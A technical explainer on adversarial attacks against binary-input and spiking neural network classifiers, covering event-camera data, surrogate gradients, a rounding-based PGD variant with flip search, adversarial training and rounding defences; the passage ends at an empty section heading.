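# Adversarial attacks on binary and spiking neural network inputs

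## Binary inputs, spiking networks and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it, even though the network classified the original correctly. Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns photographs, where an attacker can change the brightness of thousands of pixels by amounts too small for a viewer to notice. Binary inputs, such as a scan in pure black and white or a list recording which features a piece of software has, consist only of 0s and 1s, so an attacker can change a value only by flipping it.

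Binary inputs are best suited to spiking neural networks. A neuron in such a network adds up its input over time and sends a 1 (a spike) when the total crosses a threshold, and a 0 otherwise. Engineers run these networks on low-power chips, often with input from a camera that also produces spikes. The standard attacks on photographs use the gradient, which measures how fast the network's error grows as each input value changes slightly. A bit can only flip between 0 and 1, so attacks on binary inputs have to turn the gradient into a set of flips, and they differ mainly in how they do this.

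### Event cameras and time bins

An ordinary camera records full frames at a fixed rate. In an event camera, or dynamic vision sensor (DVS), every pixel works independently and sends a signal only when the brightness at its own spot has changed enough. Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues (2019), in *Event-based Vision*, a survey of these sensors, give the rule for an idealised pixel without noise. Let $L$ be the logarithm of the light intensity at the pixel and $\Delta t$ the time since its last event. The pixel sends a new event as soon as

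$$L(t) - L(t - \Delta t) = pC,$$

where $C > 0$ is a fixed threshold and the polarity $p$ is $+1$ for a rise in brightness and $-1$ for a fall. An event therefore has four parts: the coordinates $x$ and $y$ of the pixel, the time $t$, which the sensor stamps with microsecond resolution, and the polarity $p$. Typical sensors have thresholds equivalent to a change in illumination of 10 to 50 percent. With $C = 0.2$, a pixel whose brightness doubles (a change of 0.69 in the logarithm) sends three events of positive polarity, whether it started out dim or bright. A motionless scene under steady light produces nothing except noise.

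A recording is thus an irregular list of events, but most software for training networks expects an array of fixed shape. Researchers usually cut the recording into short intervals, called time bins, and count the events of each polarity at each pixel in each bin. Capping every count at 1 then gives a binary array, in which an entry is 1 if at least one event of that polarity occurred at that pixel in that bin. Capping is useful because most neuromorphic processors (chips designed for spiking networks) accept only binary spikes, as Lun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, although a few, such as Intel's Loihi 2, can take whole numbers. Binning discards the exact time of each event within its bin, and capping discards repeated events.

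Three datasets recur in this literature.

- **N-MNIST** is an event version of the MNIST handwritten digits. Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues (2015), in *Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*, made it by pointing an event camera at digits on a screen and turning the camera through three small movements, 100 milliseconds apart.
- **DVS Gesture**, which some papers call IBM Gestures, holds recordings of 11 classes of human gesture under three lighting conditions. Some classes differ only in the direction of a rotation, so a classifier has to use the order of events.
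- **CIFAR10-DVS**, from Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *CIFAR10-DVS*, consists of 10,000 event streams in 10 classes, which a fixed event camera recorded while pictures from the CIFAR-10 image collection moved in front of it.

Input arrays can be large, as in N-MNIST. The digits cover 28 × 28 pixels, but the recordings measure 34 × 34 to leave room for the camera's movement, according to *Skimming Digits*, a paper on classifying this dataset. *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021) divides each 300-millisecond recording into 60 bins of 5 milliseconds. With two polarities, this comes to 2 × 34 × 34 × 60 = 138,720 bits. Flipping each bit on its own would take 138,720 evaluations of the network, or queries. Trying every pair of flips would take about 9.6 billion queries, or 111 days for one recording at one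 millisecond per query. Successful attacks on this dataset usually need many more than two flips, so exhaustive search is impractical.

The number of bits also depends on how many bins the experimenter divides each recording into. Lun and colleagues use 10 bins for the same N-MNIST recordings, which gives 23,120 bits per recording. Their DVS Gesture and CIFAR10-DVS arrays also use 10 bins but have 128 × 128 pixels, which gives 327,680 bits each.

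### The spiking neuron

The standard model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Each neuron has an internal value, its membrane potential, which rises and falls with incoming spikes and leaks away between them. In the discrete-time form that both Lun and colleagues and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, use, the potentials $u^l[t]$ of layer $l$ at time step $t$ follow

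$$u^l[t] = I^l[t] + \tau\,(1 - s^l[t-1])\,u^l[t-1], \qquad I^l[t] = b^l + W^l s^{l-1}[t],$$

$$s^l[t] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u^l[t] \ge V,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $I^l[t]$ is the layer's input at step $t$, $s^l[t]$ contains its spikes, $W^l$ and $b^l$ are its weights and biases, $V$ is the firing threshold, and $\tau$ is the fraction of the potential kept from one step to the next. The factor $1 - s^l[t-1]$ removes the old potential after a spike. This is a hard reset; some networks use a soft reset, which subtracts the threshold instead. For the first layer, $s^0[t]$ is the input array in time bin $t$.

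A single flip can delay a neuron's output or have no effect downstream. Suppose a neuron has $\tau = 0.5$, $V = 1$ and no bias, and an input of weight 0.6 spikes at every step. The potential goes 0.6, 0.9, 1.05, and the neuron fires at step three. If an attacker removes the input spike at step two, the potential goes 0.6, 0.3, 0.75, 0.975, 1.0875, and the neuron fires at step five, two steps late. If the attacker instead adds a spike at step two on another input, whose weight is 0.05, the potential goes 0.6, 0.95, 1.075. The neuron still fires at step three, so the flip changes nothing downstream.

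To classify a recording, the network runs through all $T$ time bins and counts the spikes of each neuron in its last layer, which has one neuron per class. It predicts the class whose neuron fired most often. Dividing the counts by $T$ gives firing rates, which can be used in the same loss functions as ordinary networks. *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020) uses the accumulated potentials of the output neurons instead of spike counts. With spike counts, an attack has no visible effect until it adds or removes at least one output spike.

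### Gradients through a step function

Training a network, or attacking it with gradients, requires the derivative of the loss $J$ with respect to quantities deep inside the computation. Backpropagation obtains it by applying the chain rule backwards from the output. In a spiking network the potential at one step feeds into the next, so the chain has to run backwards in time as well as down through the layers. This procedure, backpropagation through time, treats the network as if every time step were a further copy of it, connected to the copy before. For the neuron above it gives

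$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u^l[t]} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial s^l[t]}\,\frac{\partial s^l[t]}{\partial u^l[t]} + \tau\,(1 - s^l[t])\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial u^l[t+1]}.$$

The left-hand product accounts for how the neuron's spike affects the next layer and, through the reset, the neuron's own later potential. The remaining term accounts for the effect of potential that stays in the neuron until the following step. The gradient with respect to the input bits is $(W^1)^\top\, \partial J / \partial u^1[t]$, one number per bit.

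The trouble lies in $\partial s / \partial u$. A spike is a step function of the potential, flat on both sides of the threshold with a jump in between, so its true derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Spatio-Temporal Backpropagation for Training High-Performance Spiking Neural Networks*, kept the step in the forward computation and put a smooth or piecewise stand-in for its derivative, a surrogate gradient, into the backward one. The simplest of their four candidates is a rectangular window:

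$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} \approx h(u) = \begin{cases} 1/a & \text{if } |u - V| < a/2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The width $a$ is a free parameter, and the height $1/a$ keeps the area under the curve at 1. With $V = 1$ and $a = 1$, the gradient passes only through neurons with potentials between 0.5 and 1.5.

If the potentials of a whole layer lie outside the window at every time step, the input gradient is exactly zero. The left-hand product in the backward equation is then zero throughout that layer. Later time steps add nothing, because the gradient is zero at the last step, which has no successor, and therefore at every earlier step. No gradient passes to the layers below or to the input. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, counted how often this happens at the start of an attack.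 Out of about 500 N-MNIST recordings, 130 had an all-zero input gradient when the network was trained on mean squared error, and 256 when it was trained on cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification. On CIFAR10-DVS, the counts were only 41 and 32.

An input with a surrogate gradient of zero can still be vulnerable. Suppose a neuron has a potential of 0.3, which is outside the window, so its surrogate gradient is zero. Adding a spike on an input of weight 0.8 raises the potential to 1.1 and makes the neuron fire. The gradient doesn't reflect this because it describes the effect of very small changes, while a flip changes the input by a full unit.

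Widening the window lets more gradients through, but the surrogate then resembles the step less and its gradients become less accurate. Lun and colleagues trained a spiking ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs with a window of width 1, then attacked this same network with several surrogates. The one-step gradient attack (described below) fooled the network on 27 percent of the images with a window of width 0.5, 52 percent with width 1 and 64 percent with width 2. The surrogate that worked best for the attacker was not the one used in training, and Lun and colleagues go on to fit a surrogate to the attacked model.

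These results complicate any claim that spiking networks are naturally robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that one undefended architecture, SEW-ResNet, withstood gradient attacks about as well as several purpose-built defences, and links this to input gradients that are mostly zero. Gradient masking could also explain the result, since adversarial examples may exist nearby without the gradients leading to them. The paper checks the size of the gradients to rule this out. That check seems weak for binary inputs, because flipping a single input bit can have a large effect even where the surrogate gradient is zero. A gradient-free search would be a more direct test.

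### Gradient attacks on continuous inputs

An attacker looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss $J(f(x + \delta), c)$ large, where $x$ is the whole input, $f(x)$ is the network's output and $c$ is the correct class. For images, "small" usually means that no pixel changes by more than a limit $\varepsilon$, called the $L_\infty$ limit. A common choice is 8/255, or eight grey levels on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file.

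The fast gradient sign method uses this allowance in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x), c))\big).$$

Clipping keeps every pixel within the valid range. If each pixel $i$ changes by $\delta_i$, the loss changes, to first order, by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$. When each $\delta_i$ can lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, this sum is largest if every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. The maximum is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny because there are many pixels.

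Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x^{(k)}), c))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. Sharmin and colleagues, for example, take seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Many versions start from a random point inside the allowed region. Both methods work unchanged on a spiking network, except that surrogate gradients replace the true ones.

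### Counting flips

Neither formula works on binary inputs. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the fast gradient sign method turns a 0 into 0.03, which is not a valid input, and rounding turns it back into 0. Changing $\varepsilon$ does not help, because a bit can change only by 0 or 1. Any limit below 1 permits no flips, while a limit of 1 lets an attacker flip every bit, which is enough to replace a recording of a 3 with a recording of an 8 or with solid white.

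Yu et al. and Lun et al. therefore keep the $L_\infty$ limit for images and arrays of whole-number counts, but measure perturbations of binary arrays by their $L_0$ size, the number of flips. The usual norms offer little alternative for binary arrays, because each entry of $\delta$ is $-1$, 0 or 1. The sum of $|\delta_i|^q$ then equals the number of flips for any positive $q$, so the $L_1$ size is the number of flips and the $L_2$ size is its square root.

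Flipping bit $i$ raises a 0 or lowers a 1, so to first order it changes the loss by roughly $(1 - 2x_i)\,g_i$. An attacker with a budget of $k$ flips would choose the $k$ bits with the largest values of this quantity. Yu and colleagues describe most attacks on binary event data as variations on this pattern, in which the attacker scores the candidate bits, selects some within the budget, and projects the result back onto valid arrays. The approximation is poor for a step as large as a flip, and flips interact, since two spikes may push a neuron over its threshold when neither would alone. Some methods therefore keep a continuous copy of the input on which small updates can accumulate (the straight-through estimator), and others use extra queries to test the selected flips.

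An $L_0$ size can look small or large depending on what it is compared with. Lun and colleagues describe 800 flips on CIFAR10-DVS as 0.24 percent of the input, counting all 327,680 bits, but event arrays consist mostly of 0s. In an experiment on a neuromorphic chip, Büchel and colleagues cut DVS Gesture recordings into 100 bins, and the successful attacks added a median of 903 spikes, or 9.3 percent of those present. If the array has the sensor's full 128 × 128 resolution, those 903 flips are less than 0.03 percent of its bits. The share of events seems the better guide to whether anybody would notice the attack.

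### Where the attacker intervenes

Some published attacks on spiking networks alter an image before an encoder turns it into spikes, others alter the binned binary array, and others alter the raw list of events.

Many spiking networks classify ordinary images. With Poisson encoding, the encoder draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel at every time step and emits a spike if the pixel's brightness exceeds it. Sharmin and colleagues attack the image itself. They add up the gradients over all time steps, treat the spike train as its average over time, and apply the fast gradient sign method or PGD to the brightness values. Raising a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53 then produces about three more spikes in 100 time steps, at times the attacker does not control. This is a continuous attack with the usual $L_\infty$ limit, so its success rates are weak evidence of how many flips a binary input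 can withstand. It also cannot be applied directly to an event camera's recording, which has no underlying image to change.

Most attack methods in this field flip bits directly in the binned array. This produces another array, but a chip that runs in continuous time needs events. To convert the array to events, Büchel and colleagues compared it with the original array, inserted an event into the original list for each added 1, and ignored the removals, which were rare. The conversion loses information because a bin does not specify when within its few milliseconds the event should occur.

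Attacks on the raw event list avoid that conversion. *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data* (2021) shifts the times of existing events and inserts new ones, using gradients to choose when and where to add them. Yu and colleagues work on binned data and change only timing. Their attack moves spikes to other bins at the same pixel and polarity, without creating or deleting any. On DVS Gesture, it succeeded on more than 90 percent of recordings while moving fewer than 2 percent of the spikes. A limit on the largest change is meaningful again here, as the maximum number of bins any spike may shift. Their counts of changes can't be compared directly with $L_0$ sizes, because moving one spike into an empty bin is one change in their count but two flips in $L_0$.

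Nearly all of these attacks assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute gradients through it. Liang and colleagues justify this as the natural starting point for studying attacks, and they include the firing thresholds in what the attacker knows. Someone with a copy of the network may still not know which surrogate gradient its developers trained it with, because the finished network doesn't use the surrogate to classify inputs. The success rate is usually the share of originally correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a misclassified version. This assumes that the attacker can feed that version to the network. For binned arrays and event lists, the attacker must therefore control the data between the camera and the network, down to single pixels and milliseconds. Büchel and colleagues acknowledge that this limits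 the practical use of their attack, which also has to compute its flips offline, after the recording is made.

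## Projected gradient descent with rounding and a search over flips

The simplest way to run PGD on a binary input is to round the input back to 0s and 1s after each gradient step, but this usually leaves it unchanged because a bit flips only if a single step moves it by more than 0.5. Büchel and colleagues instead keep an unrounded copy of the input, so that small steps can add up. At the end, they use this copy to rank the bits, then flip the bits of the original input in that order until the network's prediction changes. They call the attack continuous-discrete PGD and use it as a baseline for SpikeFool, the attack they recommend.

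### Why small steps vanish

A classifier with five input bits is enough to show the problem. It computes the score

$$s = w \cdot x + 0.2, \qquad w = (-0.9,\ -0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.3,\ -0.2),$$

and its answer depends on whether $s$ is below 0. For the input $x = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0)$ the score is $0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0$. The attacker wants to push it below 0.

The gradient of $s$ is $w$, so a step of size 0.2 against the gradient changes bit $i$ by $-0.2\,w_i$. Bit 1 rises from 0 to 0.18, bit 3 falls from 1 to 0.90, and the other bits move less. Rounding then gives $(0, 0, 1, 1, 0)$ again. The next step starts from the same input with the same gradient, so the attack can run forever without flipping a bit.

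A larger step size $\eta$ can flip bits despite the rounding. One step flips every bit that it pushes towards the other value and for which $\eta\,|w_i|$ is greater than 0.5. With $\eta = 0.6$ only bit 1 flips, which lowers the score to 0.1, and later steps change nothing. With $\eta = 1.1$ bit 3 flips as well and the score falls to −0.4, while $\eta = 3$ flips all five bits at once. An attacker would have to guess a suitable value for each network, and probably for each input, because it depends on the size of the gradient. Büchel and colleagues note that plain rounding works only if the gradient is large enough.

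### Letting the steps add up

The continuous copy $z$ starts at the original input, and its entries can take any value between 0 and 1. At each step the attack rounds the copy, computes the gradient at the rounded array, and adds the resulting update to the copy:

$$x^{(k)} = \text{round}(z^{(k)}), \qquad z^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(z^{(k)} + \alpha^{(k)}\big).$$

Here $\alpha^{(k)}$ is a step along the gradient of the loss at $x^{(k)}$. The network receives only 0s and 1s. In the example, the attacker lowers a score instead of raising a loss, and steps of size 0.2 move the copy as follows.

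| Bit | Weight | Start | After 3 steps | After 6 steps | After 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Score of the rounded copy | | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.1 |

Bit 1 crosses 0.5 at step three. After six steps, bit 3 has crossed too, and the rounded copy is $(1, 0, 0, 1, 0)$, with a score of $-0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = -0.4$. The attack has succeeded with the same step size that had no effect when it rounded the input itself.

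Until at least one entry of the copy crosses 0.5, the network receives the same array at every step, so each step computes the same gradient. This holds for both the linear example and a spiking network, as long as the network contains no randomness. A faster implementation could work out how many steps the first crossing needs and take them all at once.

For the same reason, a random starting point does little here. The pseudocode in the 2021 version of the paper begins by moving each entry of the copy away from 0 or 1 by a random amount of at most 0.01. In ordinary PGD on images, a random start changes the input and may lead the attack along a different path. Here, rounding removes the shift before the input reaches the network, so the first gradient stays the same. The shift can only slightly affect when an entry crosses 0.5, or break a tie between two entries.

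### The size of a step

The usual PGD for images uses only the sign of the gradient, but other choices are possible. *Mind the Box* (2021), a paper on sparse attacks on image classifiers, writes the step direction as a general function of the gradient, followed by a projection onto the allowed set. The pseudocode of Büchel and colleagues keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. If $g$ is the gradient, the step is

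$$\alpha = \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2^2},$$

and the attack shortens it to an $L_2$ length of 1.5 if it is longer than that. To first order, the full step raises the loss by $g \cdot \alpha = 1$, whatever the size of the gradient. Its length is $1 / \lVert g \rVert_2$, so a weak gradient produces a long step. A gradient of length 0.1, for instance, would give a step of length 10, which the attack then cuts to 1.5. This is a sensible choice for spiking networks, whose surrogate gradients can be very small. It does not help when the surrogate gradient is exactly zero, since the formula then divides zero by zero.

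The paper describes 1.5 as the maximum size of the perturbation, but the pseudocode applies it to each step separately. The published results fit the pseudocode. On black-and-white MNIST digits the attack needed a median of 50 flips, and 50 flips have an $L_2$ size of about 7.1. A limit of 1.5 on the whole perturbation would have allowed at most two flips.

The limit on each step matters more for large inputs. If the gradient had the same size at all $n$ bits and always pushed them towards their other value, a step of length 1.5 would move each entry by $1.5/\sqrt{n}$. The copy would then need about $\sqrt{n}/3$ steps to reach 0.5, which is 10 steps for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 125 for the 138,720 bits of an N-MNIST recording. Büchel and colleagues use only 50 steps, but they report that running the attack for longer improved the results little, and real gradients are far from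 even. Still, on a large array with a widely spread gradient, the copy might never cross 0.5 anywhere. All 50 steps would then compute the same gradient, and the final ranking of the bits would contain no more information than a single step.

### What the straight-through gradient gets wrong

The update to the copy relies on the straight-through estimator. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss $J$ with respect to an entry of the copy is

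$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{round}(z_i)}{\partial z_i}.$$

Rounding is a step function, like the spike, so the right-hand factor is zero almost everywhere. The straight-through estimator replaces this factor with 1, which passes the gradient at the rounded array to the copy unchanged. An attack on a spiking network therefore relies on both this approximation and the surrogate gradient.

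The estimate is biased because the slope at 0 can differ from the effect of a whole flip, $J(1) - J(0)$. For example, the single-bit loss functions $J_A(x) = x$ and $J_B(x) = 3x^2 - 2x$ both equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, but their slopes at 0 are 1 and −2. With $J_B$, the gradient would push the copy below 0, clipping would return it to 0, and the attack would never flip the bit, even though the flip raises the loss by 1.

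Averaging over many samples doesn't remove the error. Suppose the attack rounded at random, so that the bit was 1 with probability $z$ and 0 otherwise. The expected loss would be $(1 - z)\,J(0) + z\,J(1)$, which has slope $J(1) - J(0) = 1$ for both functions. The straight-through estimate instead averages the slopes at 0 and 1, which for $J_B$ gives $-2(1 - z) + 4z = 6z - 2$. At $z = 0.1$ this is −1.4, while the true slope is 1.

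An attacker could instead avoid the rounding by computing the gradient at the unrounded copy. The network would then receive 0.54 of a spike at one pixel and 0.24 at another. Its neurons might fire at quite different times than they would on any real recording, and the gradient would apply to that unrealistic case. Büchel and colleagues compute their gradients at inputs the network could actually receive, which seems the better compromise, although the bias remains.

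### Flipping the bits in order

Rounding the final copy often flips more bits than the attack needs. After nine steps, the rounded copy in the example has four flips and a score of −1.1, far below the 0 that the attacker has to get under. The search over flips deals with this. It measures how far each entry of the copy has moved,

$$d_i = |z_i - x_i|,$$

sorts the bits from the largest distance to the smallest, and goes back to the original input. It then flips the bits one at a time in that order, keeps every flip, and evaluates the network after each one. It stops as soon as the class changes.

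After nine steps, the order in the example is 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Flipping bit 1 lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.1, and then flipping bit 3 lowers it to −0.4, so the search stops. Two flips is the minimum for this input, because no single flip lowers the score by more than 0.9.

The search can also succeed where the rounded copy fails. After three steps only bit 1 has crossed 0.5, and the rounded copy has a score of 0.1. But bit 3 ranks next, with a distance of 0.30, so the search flips it and succeeds. One step would have given the same order, because in a linear model the first gradient gives the effect of flipping each bit. Further steps matter only in networks where flipping one bit changes the gradient at others.

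Clipping keeps each entry between 0 and 1, so an entry can move away from its original value only towards the opposite bit. If the gradient pushes a 0 down or a 1 up, the entry doesn't move and its distance stays 0. The search then reaches that bit only after the bits that moved towards a flip.

Clipping can also destroy the ranking, because every entry that has moved all the way from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, has distance 1, whatever its gradients were. More steps can therefore make the order worse. In the example, bits 1 and 3 tie after 10 steps, and all five bits tie after 25. An implementation could avoid this by adding up the unclipped updates separately and sorting by those totals.

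Sign steps produce ties from the start. If every step moves each bit of the example by 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score, all five entries cross 0.5 at step three. The rounded copy then has five flips, and every bit has moved the same distance, 0.6, so the search result depends on how the sorting routine orders equal values. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the search succeeds after two flips, with a score of −0.3. In the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, it needs four flips, and the score after each is 0.8, 0.5, 0.0 and −0.4.

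In a real network, the sign at a given bit may change from step to step, which breaks some of the ties, but the distances remain coarse. After 50 steps of equal size, an entry that has not reached the opposite end can be at only 51 different distances from its start. For an N-MNIST recording, that is an average of 2,720 bits per distance. Büchel and colleagues avoid most of these ties by keeping the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. Replacing their step with the standard sign step, for example by calling an ordinary PGD routine from an attack library, would lose most of the information the search relies on.

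### The cost of the search

Each flip in the search needs its own evaluation of the network, so the number of queries grows with the number of flips. On black-and-white MNIST, the attack used a median of 102 queries for a median of 50 flips, and on 200-millisecond slices of DVS Gesture it used 747 queries for 695 flips. Both cases have 52 more queries than flips, which would fit one query per flip plus 50 gradient steps and two further checks.

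On N-MNIST, where the attack failed on slightly more than half of the recordings, the median was 1,052 queries. This equals one query for each of 1,000 flips plus the same 52 other queries, so the search probably stops after 1,000 flips. If so, a failure on N-MNIST means only that flipping the first 1,000 bits in this order did not change the class. A better order or a longer search might have succeeded on some of these recordings.

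A gradient step takes more computation than a query in the search because it also needs a backward pass through the network. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, by Hou, Gao and Liu, estimates that PGD with 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as an ordinary classification, or about two classifications per step. By that estimate, the 50 steps take as much computation as 100 classifications. On the gesture recordings, the median search of 695 flips would then account for most of the computation. Because the order of the flips is fixed before the search begins, an attacker with a graphics processor can shorten the wait by evaluating the input with 1, 2, 3 and more flips in a single batch. The total number of evaluations stays the same or rises slightly.

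Bisection would reduce the number of network evaluations. The attacker first needs a number of flips $K$ that makes the network misclassify the input. Bisection then tests the input with only the first $K/2$ of those flips. If the network still classifies it correctly, the search continues between $K/2$ and $K$, and otherwise between 0 and $K/2$. With $K = 1{,}000$, this takes about 10 evaluations, while the one-by-one search might take 695.

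Bisection finds the same answer as the one-by-one search if the network, once it misclassifies the input, keeps doing so as more flips are added. This holds in the linear example because each flip in the order lowers the score. It may not hold in a spiking network. An added spike can make a neuron fire early and reset, so that it misses a later spike, or it can drive the output neuron of the correct class.

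Suppose the network misclassifies the input after 3 to 5 flips, classifies it correctly after 6 to 20, and misclassifies it again after 21 or more. The one-by-one search stops at 3. Bisection starting from $K = 32$ tests 16, 24, 20, 22 and 21, and returns 21. The result is still a valid adversarial example, but it has seven times as many flips. An attacker could measure how often this happens on event data by running both searches on a few hundred recordings.

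### Why the result may not be the smallest

Even the one-by-one search finds only the shortest successful prefix of one particular ordering of the flips. Because flips interact, the smallest successful set may be scattered through that ordering.

Suppose two neurons in the first layer are each 0.4 below their firing thresholds, and a spike from either one would change the class. The attacker can add any of four input spikes in the same time bin. Spikes A and C go to the first neuron, with weights 0.25 and 0.20, while B and D go to the second, with weights 0.24 and 0.19. If the surrogate gradient is the same at both neurons, the flips are ranked A, B, C, D. Flipping A and B raises the potentials by 0.25 and 0.24, and neither neuron fires. Flipping C as well brings the first neuron's total increase to 0.45, and it fires. The search returns three flips, although A and C would have been enough.

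More gradient steps may not correct this, because the copy's distances add up gradients from several rounded arrays, some of which already contain many flips, while the search starts again from the original input. A bit that matters only in combination with others can therefore come too early or too late in the search. An attacker could test afterwards whether the class stays wrong without each flip. This would remove B in this example, but continuous-discrete PGD does not include such a check.

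### Adversarial training with a limit of 0.5

Adversarial training attacks the network while it is learning and penalises it for the errors the attack causes. Büchel and colleagues used continuous-discrete PGD as the attack, with 5 steps instead of 50 and a limit of 0.5 on the change to any entry. A robustness weight sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss on unaltered recordings. A weight of zero gives ordinary training, and a higher weight puts more emphasis on resisting the attack but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

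They left out the search over flips because it was too slow. The full attack took a median of 16.7 seconds on a gesture recording. At that rate, one pass through 10,000 training recordings would take about 46 hours. Training needs many passes, and each pass needs new adversarial examples because the network keeps changing.

Without the search, the limit of 0.5 falls on the value where rounding switches from 0 to 1. An entry that starts at 0 or 1 can move no further than 0.5. If the attack rounds its result, whether an entry flips depends on how the software rounds 0.5. PyTorch, the library in which Büchel and colleagues simulate their networks, rounds halves to the nearest even number, which here is 0. The attack could then remove a spike by pushing its entry all the way to the limit, but it could never add one. If halves were rounded up instead, it could add spikes but never remove them.

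This could matter a good deal for the defence, because SpikeFool adds about 28 spikes for every one it removes on N-MNIST. A network trained only on removals would not have been directly trained on additions, which make up most of SpikeFool's changes. Moving the limit slightly would not give finer control, because no bit can flip at 0.49 and every bit can flip at 0.51.

If the training attack passes fractions to the network without rounding them, a limit of 0.5 per entry lets it set the whole array to 0.5. All recordings then look the same, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, applies this argument to Sabre, a defence for image classifiers whose developers reported about 93 percent accuracy at a limit of 0.5. Five gradient steps may well fail to find such an array, so training can still make progress, but the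 network learns to resist fractional spikes that a binary chip never receives.

For training, a limit of $k$ flips would suit binary inputs better. The attack could compute one gradient per recording, flip the $k$ highest-ranked bits, and skip both the copy and the search.

### Rounding as a defence

A defender can also put the rounding inside the model, for instance by having the classifier turn each greyscale image into pure black and white before processing it. The attacker still changes brightness by small continuous amounts, which the defender hopes rounding will erase. Rounding also stops an ordinary gradient attack, because its derivative is zero. Carlini's analysis of Sabre separates these two effects, because Sabre's developers changed their code several times in response to his attacks, and two of the versions rounded the image.

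Sabre filters an image before a neural network classifies it. After Carlini broke the original version, its developers added a rounding step that was meant to have a usable gradient. For a scaled brightness $v$, the published code works out to

$$r(v) = \text{round}(v) - c\,v,$$

apart from small shifts in where the rounding switches, with a small positive constant $c$. The slope is $-c$ almost everywhere. The output of true rounding rises with $v$, if only in jumps, so this gradient points the wrong way, and PGD moved away from the adversarial examples.

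Carlini wrapped the function in a straight-through estimator. With brightness rounded to tenths, the attack succeeded on 100 percent of images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. He had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself, using the developers' code. With MNIST rounded to 0 or 1, the same attack succeeded on only 21 percent of images.

The attacker's limit explains much of the gap. In the Sabre evaluation, an attacker can change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.3. Rounding to 0 or 1 switches at 0.5, so only pixels with an original brightness between 0.2 and 0.8 can flip. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and the grey ones lie mainly along the edges of the strokes. With rounding to tenths, the attacker can still move every pixel by about three levels, so the rounding removes hardly any of the attacker's freedom.

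On CIFAR-10, rounding to tenths as a defence may even help the attacker, because it can enlarge small changes. The attacker can change each brightness value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. If the values are spread evenly, about 63 percent of them are close enough to a rounding threshold to be pushed across it. Each value that crosses changes by 0.1 after rounding, more than three times the limit.

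A later version of Sabre rounded to eight levels and supplied no gradient, so PGD made no progress and the defence seemed to classify 90 percent of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. When Carlini left the rounding out while computing the attack and restored it for the final test, accuracy fell to 0 percent. This method has nearly the same effect as a straight-through wrapper.

The straight-through estimator can also weaken an attack. The original Sabre had no rounding, and its filter already had a useful gradient, but its developers evaluated it with a straight-through wrapper that replaced this gradient with a much poorer one. They said they wanted to ensure differentiability regardless of implementation details. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy on attacked MNIST images dropped below 5 percent, and increasing the number of attack steps from 7 to 100 reduced it to 0. An evaluation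 should therefore use the estimator only for operations that have no useful derivative.

The 21 percent success rate on binarised MNIST is a poor guide to how well an attacker could do by changing the binary image directly. Continuous-discrete PGD fooled an undefended network on 98.9 percent of black-and-white MNIST digits, because it could flip any pixel and was not subject to the 0.3 limit. A stronger attack might also exceed 21 percent against the rounding defence. Carlini compares the 21 percent with the 13 percent that an earlier paper reported for binarisation alone, and concludes that the rest of Sabre weakens the defence. But the two figures come from different experiments, so part of the difference could also be due to a stronger attack.

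Carlini points out in his reply to the developers that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them and use only the loss. On binarised MNIST, such an attacker could search directly over the grey pixels that can flip within the limit. If that search also failed on most images, the remaining robustness would come from the small number of available flips, and the bias of the straight-through gradient would matter less.

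## Black-and-white images and software features

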